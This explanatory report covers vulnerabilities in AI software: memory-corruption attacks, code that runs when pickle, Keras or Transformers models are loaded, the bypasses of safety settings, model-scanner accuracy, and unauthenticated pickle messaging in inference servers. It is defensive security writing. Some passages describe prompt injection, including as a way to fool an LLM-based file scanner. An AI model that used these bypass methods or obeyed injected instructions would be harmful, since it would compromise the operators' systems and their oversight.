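# Code injection, control-flow hijacking and data-flow attacks on AI software

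## The layers of AI software and the kinds of attack on them

A trained AI model is a large collection of numbers. To answer a question with it, a computer needs a program that accepts the question, libraries that do the arithmetic, and drivers that operate the chips. The AI software stack is all the software between a user's request and the hardware. Like other software, it contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to break a security rule. Some let an outsider run programs on the machine, alter the numbers a model computes with, or stop the service, all without access to the model's training. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) showed this early in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, which describes flaws in three frameworks of the time and the libraries they depended on.

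### The path of a request

vLLM is an open-source inference server, a program that loads a trained model and answers requests with it. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, it splits the work among several processes, which are separately running programs with their own memory. When a user sends a language model a photograph and a question about it, the API server receives the request over the web, breaks the text into tokens (the word fragments on which language models operate) and decodes the photograph. It sends the result to the engine core through a messaging library, ZeroMQ. There, a scheduler loops constantly, choosing which users' requests to advance at each step. The engine core also manages the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a text without recomputing its beginning.

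Each GPU, the type of chip on which large models usually run, has its own worker process that does the arithmetic. A server with four GPUs has six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers. A server with eight GPUs that runs four copies of the model has 17 processes.

Each worker holds the model as an object in PyTorch, a framework, or library of ready-made parts, for building and running neural networks. Red Hat's *Understanding ATen* (2026) traces how PyTorch multiplies two tensors (arrays of numbers). The Python call goes first to automatically generated C++ code, then through a layer that keeps records for training, and then to a dispatcher. The dispatcher checks which device holds the tensors and selects the matching version of the operation, in this case the one for NVIDIA's GPUs. That version calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which starts a kernel,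 a small compiled program that runs on the GPU. The GPU driver, the system software that controls the device, sits between the library and the chip. The result then travels back up, the API server turns the new token into text, and the cycle starts again for the next token.

### Compiled code under a Python surface

People who use PyTorch mostly write Python, an interpreted language. A program called the interpreter carries out their instructions one by one, making checks as it goes. For example, a request for the eleventh item of a ten-item list only produces an error message. In C and C++, a compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions before it runs. The compiled program runs much faster, partly because it leaves out such checks.

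Much of a "Python framework" is written in other languages to make it faster. *PyTorch* (2019) explains that most of PyTorch is written in C++ for this reason. The C++ core could also compute derivatives without holding standard Python's global lock, which let only one thread of a program run at a time. Code for NVIDIA's GPUs is written in CUDA, the company's extension of C++. PyTorch supports more than 2,000 operations by Red Hat's count, and an operation can have separate versions for chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Apple and others. PyTorch's *ATen* documentation describes ATen, a C++ library, as the foundation for all of PyTorch. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* had already noted in 2006 that even programs in type-safe languages, which rule out stray memory access, depend on libraries and runtimes written in unsafe ones.

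How those libraries use memory determines what can go wrong in them. Memory is a long row of bytes, each with a numbered address. A pointer is a stored address. To hold data, a program reserves a stretch of bytes, called a buffer, and keeps a pointer to its start. Other stored addresses point to instructions. When one function calls another, the machine stores the address where it will resume afterwards, called the return address. A program may also keep a function pointer, which is the address of a function it will call later. These instruction addresses can lie in the same memory as ordinary data, sometimes right next to it.

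*SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, points out that in C and C++ the programmer alone is responsible for staying inside buffers and releasing memory correctly. It divides the start of every memory attack into two steps. First, a pointer becomes invalid, either because it has moved past the end of its buffer or because the program has released the memory it points to. Then the program reads or writes through that pointer. If the memory had already been released, the error is called a use-after-free.

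Tensors make mistakes of this kind easy. A tensor consists of a pointer to a buffer and a description of the data's shape, the distance in memory between neighbouring elements, and the starting position. Transposing a matrix changes the description without moving any data. PyTorch can likewise share an array with NumPy, another numerical library, with each library keeping its own description of the same bytes. This saves a lot of time, but a compiled routine that relies on a false description will compute addresses outside the buffer.

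### Where untrusted data enters

A trust boundary is the point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of a system. Xiao and colleagues named three sources of malformed data for an image classifier: input pictures, training data, and models built by others. A language-model server can receive malformed data from more sources than these.

User input is an obvious route for attack, and it now includes pictures and sound as well as text. Pictures and sound need decoders, and many servers will fetch a file from a web address that the user supplies. vLLM's *Security* documentation warns that the address may lead to a machine inside the operator's own network that outsiders could not otherwise reach, and that a small compressed file may unpack into gigabytes. By default, vLLM limits downloads to 256 megabytes, pictures to about 179 million pixels and recordings to ten minutes.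 It also checks the declared shape of any tensor that a client sends, since a few hundred bytes can describe an array of hundreds of gigabytes.

Model files often come from strangers, and those saved in pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, can make a program call functions as it loads them. Cache files carry a similar risk. vLLM loads them without checking their integrity, so anyone who can write to the cache directory may be able to run code on the server.

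Training data and users' input normally reach different programs at different times, but users' input can end up in the training set if developers keep training the model on data collected in operation. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a system of this kind.

Much AI software is built on the assumption that messages between its processes come from inside the system. vLLM's developers describe all traffic between the machines of a multi-machine installation as "insecure by default". The PyTorch component that carries part of this traffic neither encrypts messages nor checks who is connecting, and it can listen on every network interface of the machine. PyTorch's developers chose this design for speed and assumed that the network would be private. The trust boundary is therefore the operator's firewall, if there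 is one. An API key, the password that a client sends with each request, protects vLLM's main web routes but leaves others on the same server open, including one that pauses the service and one that updates the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

Model-generated text is the entry point with the least precedent in older software. An application may pass this text to a component that acts on it. For example, vLLM has a tool, off by default, that runs model-written Python inside a container, a partly isolated environment. The container has no network isolation unless the operator adds it. Anyone who can get text into the model's input can influence its output, so the output deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy part of that input.

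### Four kinds of attack

Code injection makes a program run attacker-supplied data as code. Control-flow hijacking changes which instructions a running program executes next, usually by overwriting a stored code address. A data-flow attack changes the data a program computes with while its instructions run in their intended order. Denial of service, in which a service crashes, hangs or becomes too slow to use, is an outcome rather than a mechanism, so it can overlap with the other three. Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine over a network, is also an outcome and can result from injection or hijacking.

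An image decoder shows how similar these attacks can be. Some image formats contain a palette, a table of colours, and describe each pixel by its entry number in the table. Suppose a decoder reserves 1,024 bytes, enough for 256 entries of 4 bytes each, but copies as many entries as the file's header specifies without checking that number against 256. If the header specifies 300, the decoder writes 1,200 bytes, and the last 176 overwrite whatever the program stores next in memory. This is memory corruption. Xiao and colleagues found a flaw of exactly this form, since patched, in the image library OpenCV.

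The effect of the 176 bytes depends on what they overwrite. If they overwrite a classifier's scores, one number for each kind of object, whoever made the file sets the scores and so chooses the label. This is a data-flow attack, because the program still picks the highest score as its programmers intended. The overwrite must come after the model has written its scores and before the program reads them, as could happen on a server that decodes one picture while it classifies another. If the bytes overwrite a function pointer instead, the program will later jump to an address taken from the file, and the attacker has hijacked its control flow. If they overwrite nothing the attacker can use, the program may crash, which is denial of service. The same missing check allows all three outcomes, so a report that a malformed file "only" crashes a program is weak evidence that the flaw is minor.

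Code injection can work without an out-of-bounds write or a corrupted pointer. Python's interpreter, database engines and template systems all accept text as instructions. If a program passes an attacker's data to one of them as instructions, it executes them. Bounds checks and memory-safe languages do not prevent this, because the program is doing what its developers wrote. The developers have to stop passing the data to the interpreter, or pass it to something that can only read it as data.

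The classic attack that Szekeres and colleagues describe combined injection and hijacking. The attacker wrote machine instructions into a buffer, then changed a return address to point to them. Modern processors can mark data memory as non-executable, which largely stopped this attack. Attackers turned to return-oriented programming, which hijacks a program without injecting code by chaining together short pieces of the program's own code. Szekeres and colleagues also distinguish the information leak, in which a bad pointer makes the program reveal data. Leaks are useful for hijacking because attackers often need to learn where the code is in memory.

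### The origin of the distinctions

"Intended order" needs a more exact definition because programs branch, and changed data can send a program down a different branch. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005), a paper from general security research, bases its definition on a program's control-flow graph, a map of every transfer of control that the program may make, drawn up before it runs. Control-flow integrity is the rule that execution must follow a path on this map. Most jumps have a fixed destination and need no check while the program runs. The others need a check because they look up their destination, and an attacker may have changed it.

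The paper's example is a sorting routine that receives a pointer to a comparison function, either "less than" or "greater than". Both functions get the same label, and a check before the call confirms that the destination carries it. Abadi and colleagues designed the scheme to hold even against an attacker who can write to all of the program's data memory, and proved it correct for a simplified machine. They acknowledged that it does not stop attacks that follow only paths the program permits. For example, an attacker who replaces the pointer to one comparison function with a pointer to the other passes the check, and the list is sorted in reverse order.

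*Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2005) showed the same year how much that gap mattered. It defines control data as values that the processor at some point loads as the address of its next instruction, such as return addresses and function pointers, and calls everything else non-control data. Within non-control data, it identifies configuration settings, user input, user identities and the variables behind yes-or-no decisions as critical to security. Chen and colleagues built working attacks on real file, web and remote-login servers. In one of them, a flaw in the file server WU-FTPD let them overwrite the server's stored copy of a user's identity number. The server briefly took on administrator rights to open a connection, as it routinely did, and then failed to give them up, even though every instruction ran in a permitted order. Chen and colleagues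 suspected that attackers favoured control data because such attacks were easier to build and required less knowledge of the particular program, and that better defences would change this preference.

*Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can get very far by altering a few values in a program. The method needs a loop in the vulnerable program that the attacker can keep running, with ordinary instructions inside it that add, copy or look up values. By corrupting the addresses these instructions operate on, the attacker makes each pass through the loop perform one step of a different computation. Hu and colleagues showed that the method is Turing-complete, meaning it can in principle express any computation. In nine real programs they counted 7,518 usable instruction sequences and 5,052 loops to chain them. Eight of the nine had the parts for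 arbitrary computation, but the team confirmed that Turing-complete attacks were possible in only two, and it built its exploits partly by hand. One exploit got around an implementation of control-flow integrity by changing the permissions on protected memory, which suggests that attackers can also use data attacks to hijack control flow.

Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues (2019), in *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks*, judged that the threat from these attacks had not been adequately addressed, and Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, reached the same conclusion. The meaning of "data-flow attack" varies. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* reasonably counts control-flow hijacks among the attacks that subvert data flow, because they too begin with a write to the wrong memory location. The narrower usage reserves the term for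 attacks in which execution stays within the program's control-flow graph.

The narrower usage is more helpful for AI software. *PyTorch* describes a strict separation between control (the branches and loops that the main processor handles) and the flow of tensors through a sequence of operations. Nearly every picture takes the same path through the code of a simple image classifier, as Xiao and colleagues observed when they tried to test one. Whether the answer is right therefore depends almost entirely on data (weights, intermediate values and scores), which control-flow integrity does not protect.

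### Attacks that need no software flaw

Much of the research on AI security concerns other kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input, often a picture with changes too slight for people to notice, that a model misclassifies. Data poisoning plants misleading examples in a training set. Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model will read, for instance on a web page. All three would still work if the software stack had no programming errors, because the software would be correctly computing what the model's weights prescribe, whereas an attack on the software, such as the oversized palette, would fail.

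Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) describe this difference as one between "algorithmic" and "system" attacks in *SoK*, a survey of threats to systems that combine several models. Official catalogues do not always cover both. Kiribuchi and colleagues list code injection among eleven attacks on AI systems, separately from prompt injection, poisoning and evasion (the use of adversarial examples). They found no counterpart for code injection in the 2025 taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so a security team that used only that taxonomy could overlook it.

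An attacker can combine the two kinds of attack. Someone who wants a wrong label can overwrite the scores or make the program skip the model, without needing an adversarial example. Xiao and colleagues observed that a framework's decoder and an ordinary image viewer can interpret the same file differently. This makes poisoning easier to hide, because the person who inspects the training set sees a different image from the one used to train the model. Prompt injection turns into code injection when an application runs code that a manipulated model has written. Banerjee and colleagues sketch a longer chain as an illustration, in which an injected prompt triggers a bug in a library and the bug causes rapid repeated access to memory beside the model's weights. The electrical disturbance flips bits in the weights, an effect known as Rowhammer, and the model can then give wrong answers.

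### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

A disclosed vulnerability normally receives a public identifier, called a CVE number. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) is a typical record from a database of flaws in open-source software. It describes a flaw in the top layer of vLLM, where a web component relied too heavily on the servers beneath it, so a client could use the service without the API key. The record lists the affected versions, from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0, and a code for the type of weakness. It also lists two identifiers for the same flaw from other catalogues, so anyone who adds up entries from several databases may count it more than once.

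The usual measure of severity is CVSS, a score from 0 to 10 calculated from a short list of ratings. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, on a remote code execution flaw in vLLM's messages between machines, lists a score of 8.0, or "High". The attacker must be on an adjacent network and have some basic access, but the attack is not complex, needs no action by a user, and can compromise the secrecy, correctness and availability of the system. If the same flaw could be attacked from anywhere on the internet, the score would be 8.8. The score does not reflect how many installations are exposed. This flaw affects only an older engine, off by default since version 0.8.0, and only when it runs across several machines. vLLM's developers decided not to fix it and advise anyone with such a set-up to use a secure network.

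Severity scores have also become less complete. NIST used to try to add scores and product lists to every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database, but in April 2026 it limited this work to CVEs that meet certain criteria. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) expected 65,632 new CVEs for 2026, up from a forecast of 43,757 three months earlier. Gamblin attributed almost all of the difference to two organisations that had greatly expanded their activity, not to software suddenly becoming less secure. A missing NIST score therefore does not mean that a flaw is harmless, and a rising count of CVEs in a project such as vLLM may partly reflect how many people are looking for flaws.

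## Code that runs when a model file is loaded

Some flaws with very high CVSS scores in AI software occur in a routine step, loading a model that someone else has published. Loading weights just copies numbers into memory, but the program also needs information about what layers the model has, how they connect, and which Python objects represent them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to store this information. A data-based format describes the model and leaves the loading library to build it. A code-based format contains instructions for building the model, so a file in this format is a program, and its author decides what it does.

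### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle is the usual code-based format for models. To read a pickle file, Python runs a small virtual machine, a program that carries out instructions in its own simple language. The machine keeps its working values on a stack, where instructions add and remove values at the top. Most instructions are routine, such as placing a number on the stack or gathering items into a list. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, single out three groups that matter for security: instructions that import a function or class from any installed Python module, instructions that call it, and instructions that alter an existing object.

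*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the ordinary purpose of these instructions with a small model library. The library's tensor class has a method that tells pickle to rebuild a tensor by calling a function that reads weights from disk, with a specific file name as its argument. When a developer saves the model, pickle writes the function's name and the file name into the pickle file. When someone loads the model, the machine imports the function and puts it on the stack, puts the file name on top, takes both off, calls the function with the file name, and puts the resulting tensor on the stack. Later instructions attach the tensor to the rest of the model. The last instruction stops the machine and returns the object on top of the stack to Python.

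The function named in the file need not have anything to do with models. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and the command will run while the model is still loading, before any weight is used in a calculation. The rest of the file can build a working model, so the user may notice nothing. Qin and colleagues traced a malicious file from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and recorded 258 steps, only two of which concerned the malicious call. PyTorch's own file format is an archive that stores the tensors' numbers in separate files from the pickle instructions, so the dangerous part can be a tiny share of a download of many gigabytes.

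### Documented behaviour or vulnerability

Kellas and colleagues note that researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, and Python's documentation warns that pickle data from untrusted sources can run arbitrary code. On one view, pickle works as intended, and anyone who loads an untrusted file has chosen to run whatever code it contains. Google's security team took this position in a private exchange with Digregorio and colleagues: "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." TensorFlow's developers likewise describe SavedModel, their framework's format, as insecure for untrusted models.

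The other view is based on what users expect. Digregorio and colleagues showed short pieces of loading code to 53 people who had loaded or shared models, most of them machine learning specialists. When the code loaded a PyTorch file with no restrictions on pickle, only 28 raised the possibility of arbitrary code execution. A warning in the documentation is a weak defence if nearly half of experienced users overlook the danger.

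The most useful way to tell whether code execution on loading is a vulnerability is to check what the software's developers promised. Plain pickle loading comes with no promise of safety, so whoever loads the file is responsible. If developers describe a setting as safe and a file runs code anyway, that is a vulnerability, and such cases do receive CVE numbers. A server that unpickles messages from the network is also vulnerable, because its operator never chose to run the senders' programs.

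### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch's developers kept pickle but limited what it could import. They added the weights_only setting in version 1.13, in November 2022, and it has been the default since version 2.6. It replaces the ordinary unpickler with one restricted to an allowlist of the functions and classes needed for tensors and basic Python values. If a file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error.

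The check relied on every file going through the restricted machine. The advisory in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) credits Ji'an Zhou with showing that a file could still run code with the setting on, although PyTorch's documentation had called the setting safe. The weak point was the TorchScript engine, the subject of *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the DEF CON security conference. TorchScript is a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program that can run without Python. According to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of a related talk, PyTorch passed these files to a separate engine with more than 2,000 built-in operations, two of which could read and write files on the user's computer. The allowlist did not apply to that engine.

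OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and lists PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it, but projects pinned to an older release remained exposed. The restricted machine can also contain errors. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes one that lets a crafted file corrupt memory. In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added the limits of weights_only to their security policy and documentation, according to the change history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*.

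The allowlist also stops honest users from loading some models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which the site keeps each model's files) that offered models only in pickle. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that was not on PyTorch's list. Together, these repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. Some libraries, such as the text-processing library flair, turn the setting off so that their own models will load, which removes the restriction for their users.

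In response, Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models legitimately need, and permits only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still try to do damage with the permitted functions alone.

### Keras and its safe mode

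Keras, a library for building neural networks that is closely tied to TensorFlow, had a similar problem. Its Lambda layers let a developer insert any Python expression into a network, for instance to rescale the input. The saved file contains compiled Python code, which runs when someone loads the model. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) cites CVE-2024-3660 as a case of code injection in Keras. Keras 2.13 added a safe mode, which is on by default and blocks the loading of Lambda layers that contain such code. The rest of a modern Keras file describes the network in JSON, a plain text format for data.

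Safe mode guarded only against code in Lambda layers. The JSON description also names a Python module and class for each layer, and Keras imported whatever the file named. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras would accept an ordinary function, including one that starts other programs, in place of a layer and call it while building the network. GCVE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) confirms that this worked with safe mode on. Keras 3.9 restricted imports to a list of trusted modules, mostly its own.

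That fix was also incomplete, because some functions in the trusted modules were dangerous. Digregorio and colleagues used one to switch off safe mode during loading, which let the file load a second model without restrictions (CVE-2025-9906). Keras's developers then required every imported object to be of a type meant for Keras files, and blocked several internal functions by name. In a third, simpler flaw, Keras accepted the safe-mode setting for files in its older HDF5 format but never passed it to the code that read them, so Lambda layers ran without a warning (CVE-2025-9905).

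Google's security team declined to treat this last flaw as a security issue and told the researchers that it would no longer regard safe mode as a security boundary. Keras's maintainers still fixed the flaw, in version 3.11.3. The survey found that users trusted safe mode. Turning it on in a code sample raised participants' average comfort with loading a shared model from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The survey was small and its participants were volunteers, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance.

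Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library, also uses JSON and asks the user to approve any unfamiliar types before it loads a file. Digregorio and colleagues found that its check examined one part of an entry while the loader acted on another, so a user could approve a harmless-looking name and run a different function. The maintainers fixed both flaws of this form in version 0.12.0. A loader that turns the names in a JSON file into function calls can give the file's author nearly as much power as pickle does, even though JSON cannot run by itself.

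### The Hugging Face flaw of 2026

Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and builds a model with a single command. Some models need Python code that the library does not contain, so their repositories supply it. The trust_remote_code setting controls whether Transformers may run this code, and it is off by default. Many organisations' policies for using public models depend on keeping it off, according to Pluto Security. *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how the company got around the setting.

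The setting covered only custom model code, but in March 2025 Transformers became able to import other code from Hugging Face. It could now download Python packages containing fast routines for attention, the operation with which a language model relates tokens to one another. A model's publisher could choose the routine, because Transformers copied almost every entry in the model's configuration file into its own settings, including an internal one that determined which routine to fetch. An attacker could therefore publish a model whose configuration pointed to the attacker's own package, and loading the model would run that package with no warning. The developers had partly foreseen the danger. Transformers discarded the public version of this entry when reading a configuration file and removed the internal version when writing one, but it did not discard the internal version when reading.

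Pluto Security reported the flaw on February 23, 2026, and Transformers 5.3.0 fixed it on March 4. Transformers now ignores the internal entry and fetches packages from outside Hugging Face's official collection only if the user has turned on trust_remote_code. Pluto Security would have preferred an allowlist of acceptable entries, because blocking dangerous ones by name works only if the developers think of them all.

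Users learned of the danger much later. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability briefly, among routine fixes, and the CVE record appeared 81 days after the fix. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported the details on June 4. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix. The attack worked only if an optional package was also installed, and that package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Neither figure shows how many people were at risk, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) gives a severity score of 7.8, compared with the 9.6 that Pluto Security had proposed. In May 2026, the entry listed no known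 exploitation.

OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a second way to bypass the same setting, in Transformers 5.2.0. When a user loaded a LightGlue model, Transformers read the value of trust_remote_code from the model's own configuration file, so an attacker could grant the permission the user had refused.

In PyTorch, Keras and Transformers, the check covered the route its developers had in mind, but the loader had another route that the check did not cover. Pluto Security sensibly concludes that loading any untrusted model should be treated as running untrusted code, whatever the settings. It recommends loading such models in an isolated process that has no passwords or keys and cannot open outside connections.

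### Formats that hold only data

Another approach is to leave the instructions out of the file. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores only weight values, and outside auditors have examined it. GGUF, released in August 2023, is a format for loading large language models quickly. ONNX stores a network's weights along with a graph of its operations, which come from a fixed list. According to the scikit-learn documentation, ONNX is the "most secure solution" for saving the library's models, but many of them cannot be converted to it. ONNX is also better suited to running a model than to training it further.

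A fixed list of operations protects the user only if the operations are harmless. TensorFlow's SavedModel also stores a graph, but Digregorio and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can abuse TensorFlow's operations to access files and the network. ONNX has a narrower list of operations, though external libraries can extend it. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real-world attacks through either format.

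A download can still be unsafe after the instructions are removed. A program has to parse the file, and a parser written in C or C++ can have memory errors, like the image decoder that did not check the size of its palette. A file of bare weights also needs code for the model's structure. The Transformers library has this code for well-known models, but the code for a new design may have to come from the repository, so the user is again trusting a stranger's Python. Repositories and GGUF files can also include a chat template, a small program in a template language that arranges a conversation into the text a model expects.

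The attack on the Transformers flaw used only the configuration file, so storing the weights in safetensors would not have stopped it. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the repository, where an older program may still load it.

### Pickle and malicious files on public hubs

Pickle is becoming less common in new models, but it remains widespread in the models people download. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues studied 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Qin and colleagues applied a similar threshold but looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two studies identified pickle files in different ways, so their results can't be compared exactly, but the most likely reason for the gap is that new repositories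 use pickle much less than old ones. In the earlier study, repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion monthly downloads, and those with only pickle had more than 400 million.

Confirmed malicious files are rare. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, and nine malicious dataset scripts among 176,000 datasets. Some stole passwords or gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Counts of flagged models are much higher. Digregorio and colleagues report that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had flagged 51,700 models in 1.41 million repositories as having "unsafe or suspicious" issues.

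The studies' results probably differ mostly because they count different things. A scanner usually flags a file because it could do something dangerous, whether or not it does. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that none was malicious. Most were ordinary image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use.

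A rare attack can still reach many people. Pluto Security describes a 2026 case in which a repository containing password-stealing software reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Victims had to run a script by hand, so a safer model format would not have protected them.

### How well scanners work

Scanners inspect a model file without loading it. Most compare the functions it imports with a denylist of dangerous ones, an allowlist of safe ones, or both. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source scanners on 170 artificial files, grouped into 145 families so that renamed copies would not count twice. Of these families, 70 were malicious, 65 were harmless, and ten contained damaged files with no correct answer. The table omits these ten.

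| Scanner | Malicious families flagged | Harmless families flagged | Families without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 of 135 |
| Fickling | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 of 135 |
| ModelScan | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 of 135 |

Every verdict ModelScan returned was correct, so its conventional accuracy score would be perfect, but it returned no verdict for 48 of the 70 malicious families. ModelAudit detected all the malicious families, but it flagged nearly every file. Lan and colleagues point out that the harmless files it flagged did contain features that an attacker could use. That is fair, but users who see a warning on almost every file will soon ignore the warnings.

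Results were similar when Qin and colleagues ran scanners on 706 real, harmless models from Hugging Face. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 it could read. Fickling flagged 99.6% of those it could read, because its allowlist leaves out functions that machine-learning libraries routinely need.

Scanners also miss attacks. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found 22 ways in which five AI frameworks could load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded demonstration attacks to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, the site labelled two Skops files "Safe". None of its scanners supported the Skops format, and the site treated the lack of findings as a good result. It also labelled a Keras model with a harmless Lambda layer "Unsafe". In the survey, 39 of 53 people said they would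 be more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub with scanners.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tries to determine what a file does with the functions it imports. It simulates the pickle machine, recording each import, call and change without executing it. A language model then classifies the relevant steps by whether they look like the normal process of rebuilding a model. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO missed no attacks and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless files, far better than older scanners. However, the same team assembled the test set. An attacker could also try prompt injection, because some of the text given to the language model comes from the suspect file. The 0.7% error rate would still produce many false alarms in practice, about 54 for every real attack if only one file in 7,700 is malicious.

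## Code injected through network messages, expressions and generated text

A malicious model file does nothing until someone loads it. Many inference servers also read pickle data from a network connection, so an attacker who can reach that connection does not have to wait for a user to load a malicious file.

### Why worker processes exchange Python objects

The largest language models do not fit in one GPU's memory. A common solution is tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of a layer's weights. Each GPU computes part of the layer's result, and the GPUs must combine these parts before the model continues. Large installations spread this work over several machines.

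Tensors usually travel between GPUs through specialised libraries, while CPUs exchange control messages about, for example, which requests to advance and where to find a request's KV cache. In Python, a control message is often an object with many nested fields, and developers keep changing those fields. Pickle can turn almost any such object into bytes without a prior description of its format. Orca Security, a cloud security company, calls pickle "the path of least resistance" for performance-focused projects.

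The messaging library ZeroMQ made this even easier. Its Python version, pyzmq, has a function called recv_pyobj that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Developers could pass Python objects over a network connection, and they assumed that only their own processes would use it. A thread on vLLM's forum, *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, describes the server's internal sockets (the endpoints of its connections) as "not exposed for external access".

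That assumption is reasonable when all the processes run on one machine, because the messages don't have to leave it. When a model spans several machines, the messages must cross a network, and the receiving port may accept connections from any computer on it.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024 the security company Oligo examined Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications with its Llama models. Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050* describes a second server that ran beside the main web interface and carried messages between the framework's processes. The server called `recv_pyobj` on every message it received, so anyone who could reach its port could run code without a password. The flaw was in Meta's own inference component, which Llama Stack used by default. Installations that used an outside service such as AWS Bedrock for inference were not affected.

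Oligo reported the flaw on September 29, 2024, and Meta fixed it in version 0.0.41 on October 10. Meta rated the flaw's severity at 6.3, while the security company Snyk rated it at 9.3 or 9.8, depending on the version of CVSS. They probably made different assumptions about how easily an attacker could reach the port. The maintainer of pyzmq told Oligo that recv_pyobj was only for trusted sources and that Meta had made the unsafe choice by using it on an open socket. This was a fair response, although pyzmq's documentation had not made the danger clear. The maintainers have since added a warning and rewritten their examples to use signed messages.

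Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The table shows how each project had responded by November 2025, according to Oligo Security and The Hacker News.

| Project | Identifier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a new engine the default and left the flaw in the old one |
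| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added message authentication in version 0.18.2 |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | No fix |

Copying explains part of the pattern. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Llama Stack flaw was only the first one Oligo found, although The Hacker News calls it the root cause. Oligo presents no evidence that NVIDIA's developers copied anything, and some teams may have independently picked the same convenient function.

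The copying may have gone further than Oligo knew. In 2026, Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* described the same kind of flaw in AITER, a library for AMD's GPUs. The vulnerable file, shm_broadcast.py, has the same name as a file listed in GitLab's entry on the vLLM flaw, and both programs use the same pair of ZeroMQ socket types. These similarities don't prove that code was copied, but coincidence seems unlikely.

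### What the repairs changed

JSON and msgpack, a more compact binary format, can represent numbers, text and lists, but not instructions to call a function. Replacing pickle with either format therefore removes the attack, whoever sends the message. Developers then have to define how to write and rebuild each kind of object.

NVIDIA instead added HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This stops outsiders from reaching the deserialization step. But if the messages are still pickled, an attacker who steals the key or takes over one process can run code in the others.

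Sources disagree on whether the vLLM flaw was fixed. Oligo lists it as fixed, but NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* repeats the developers' statement that they would not repair the old engine because the change would be "fairly invasive". The advisory from vLLM (2025) includes the same statement but also gives 0.10.0 as the patched version. The new engine does not have the flaw, so an operator who runs it on version 0.10.0 or later is safe from this attack whichever account is correct.

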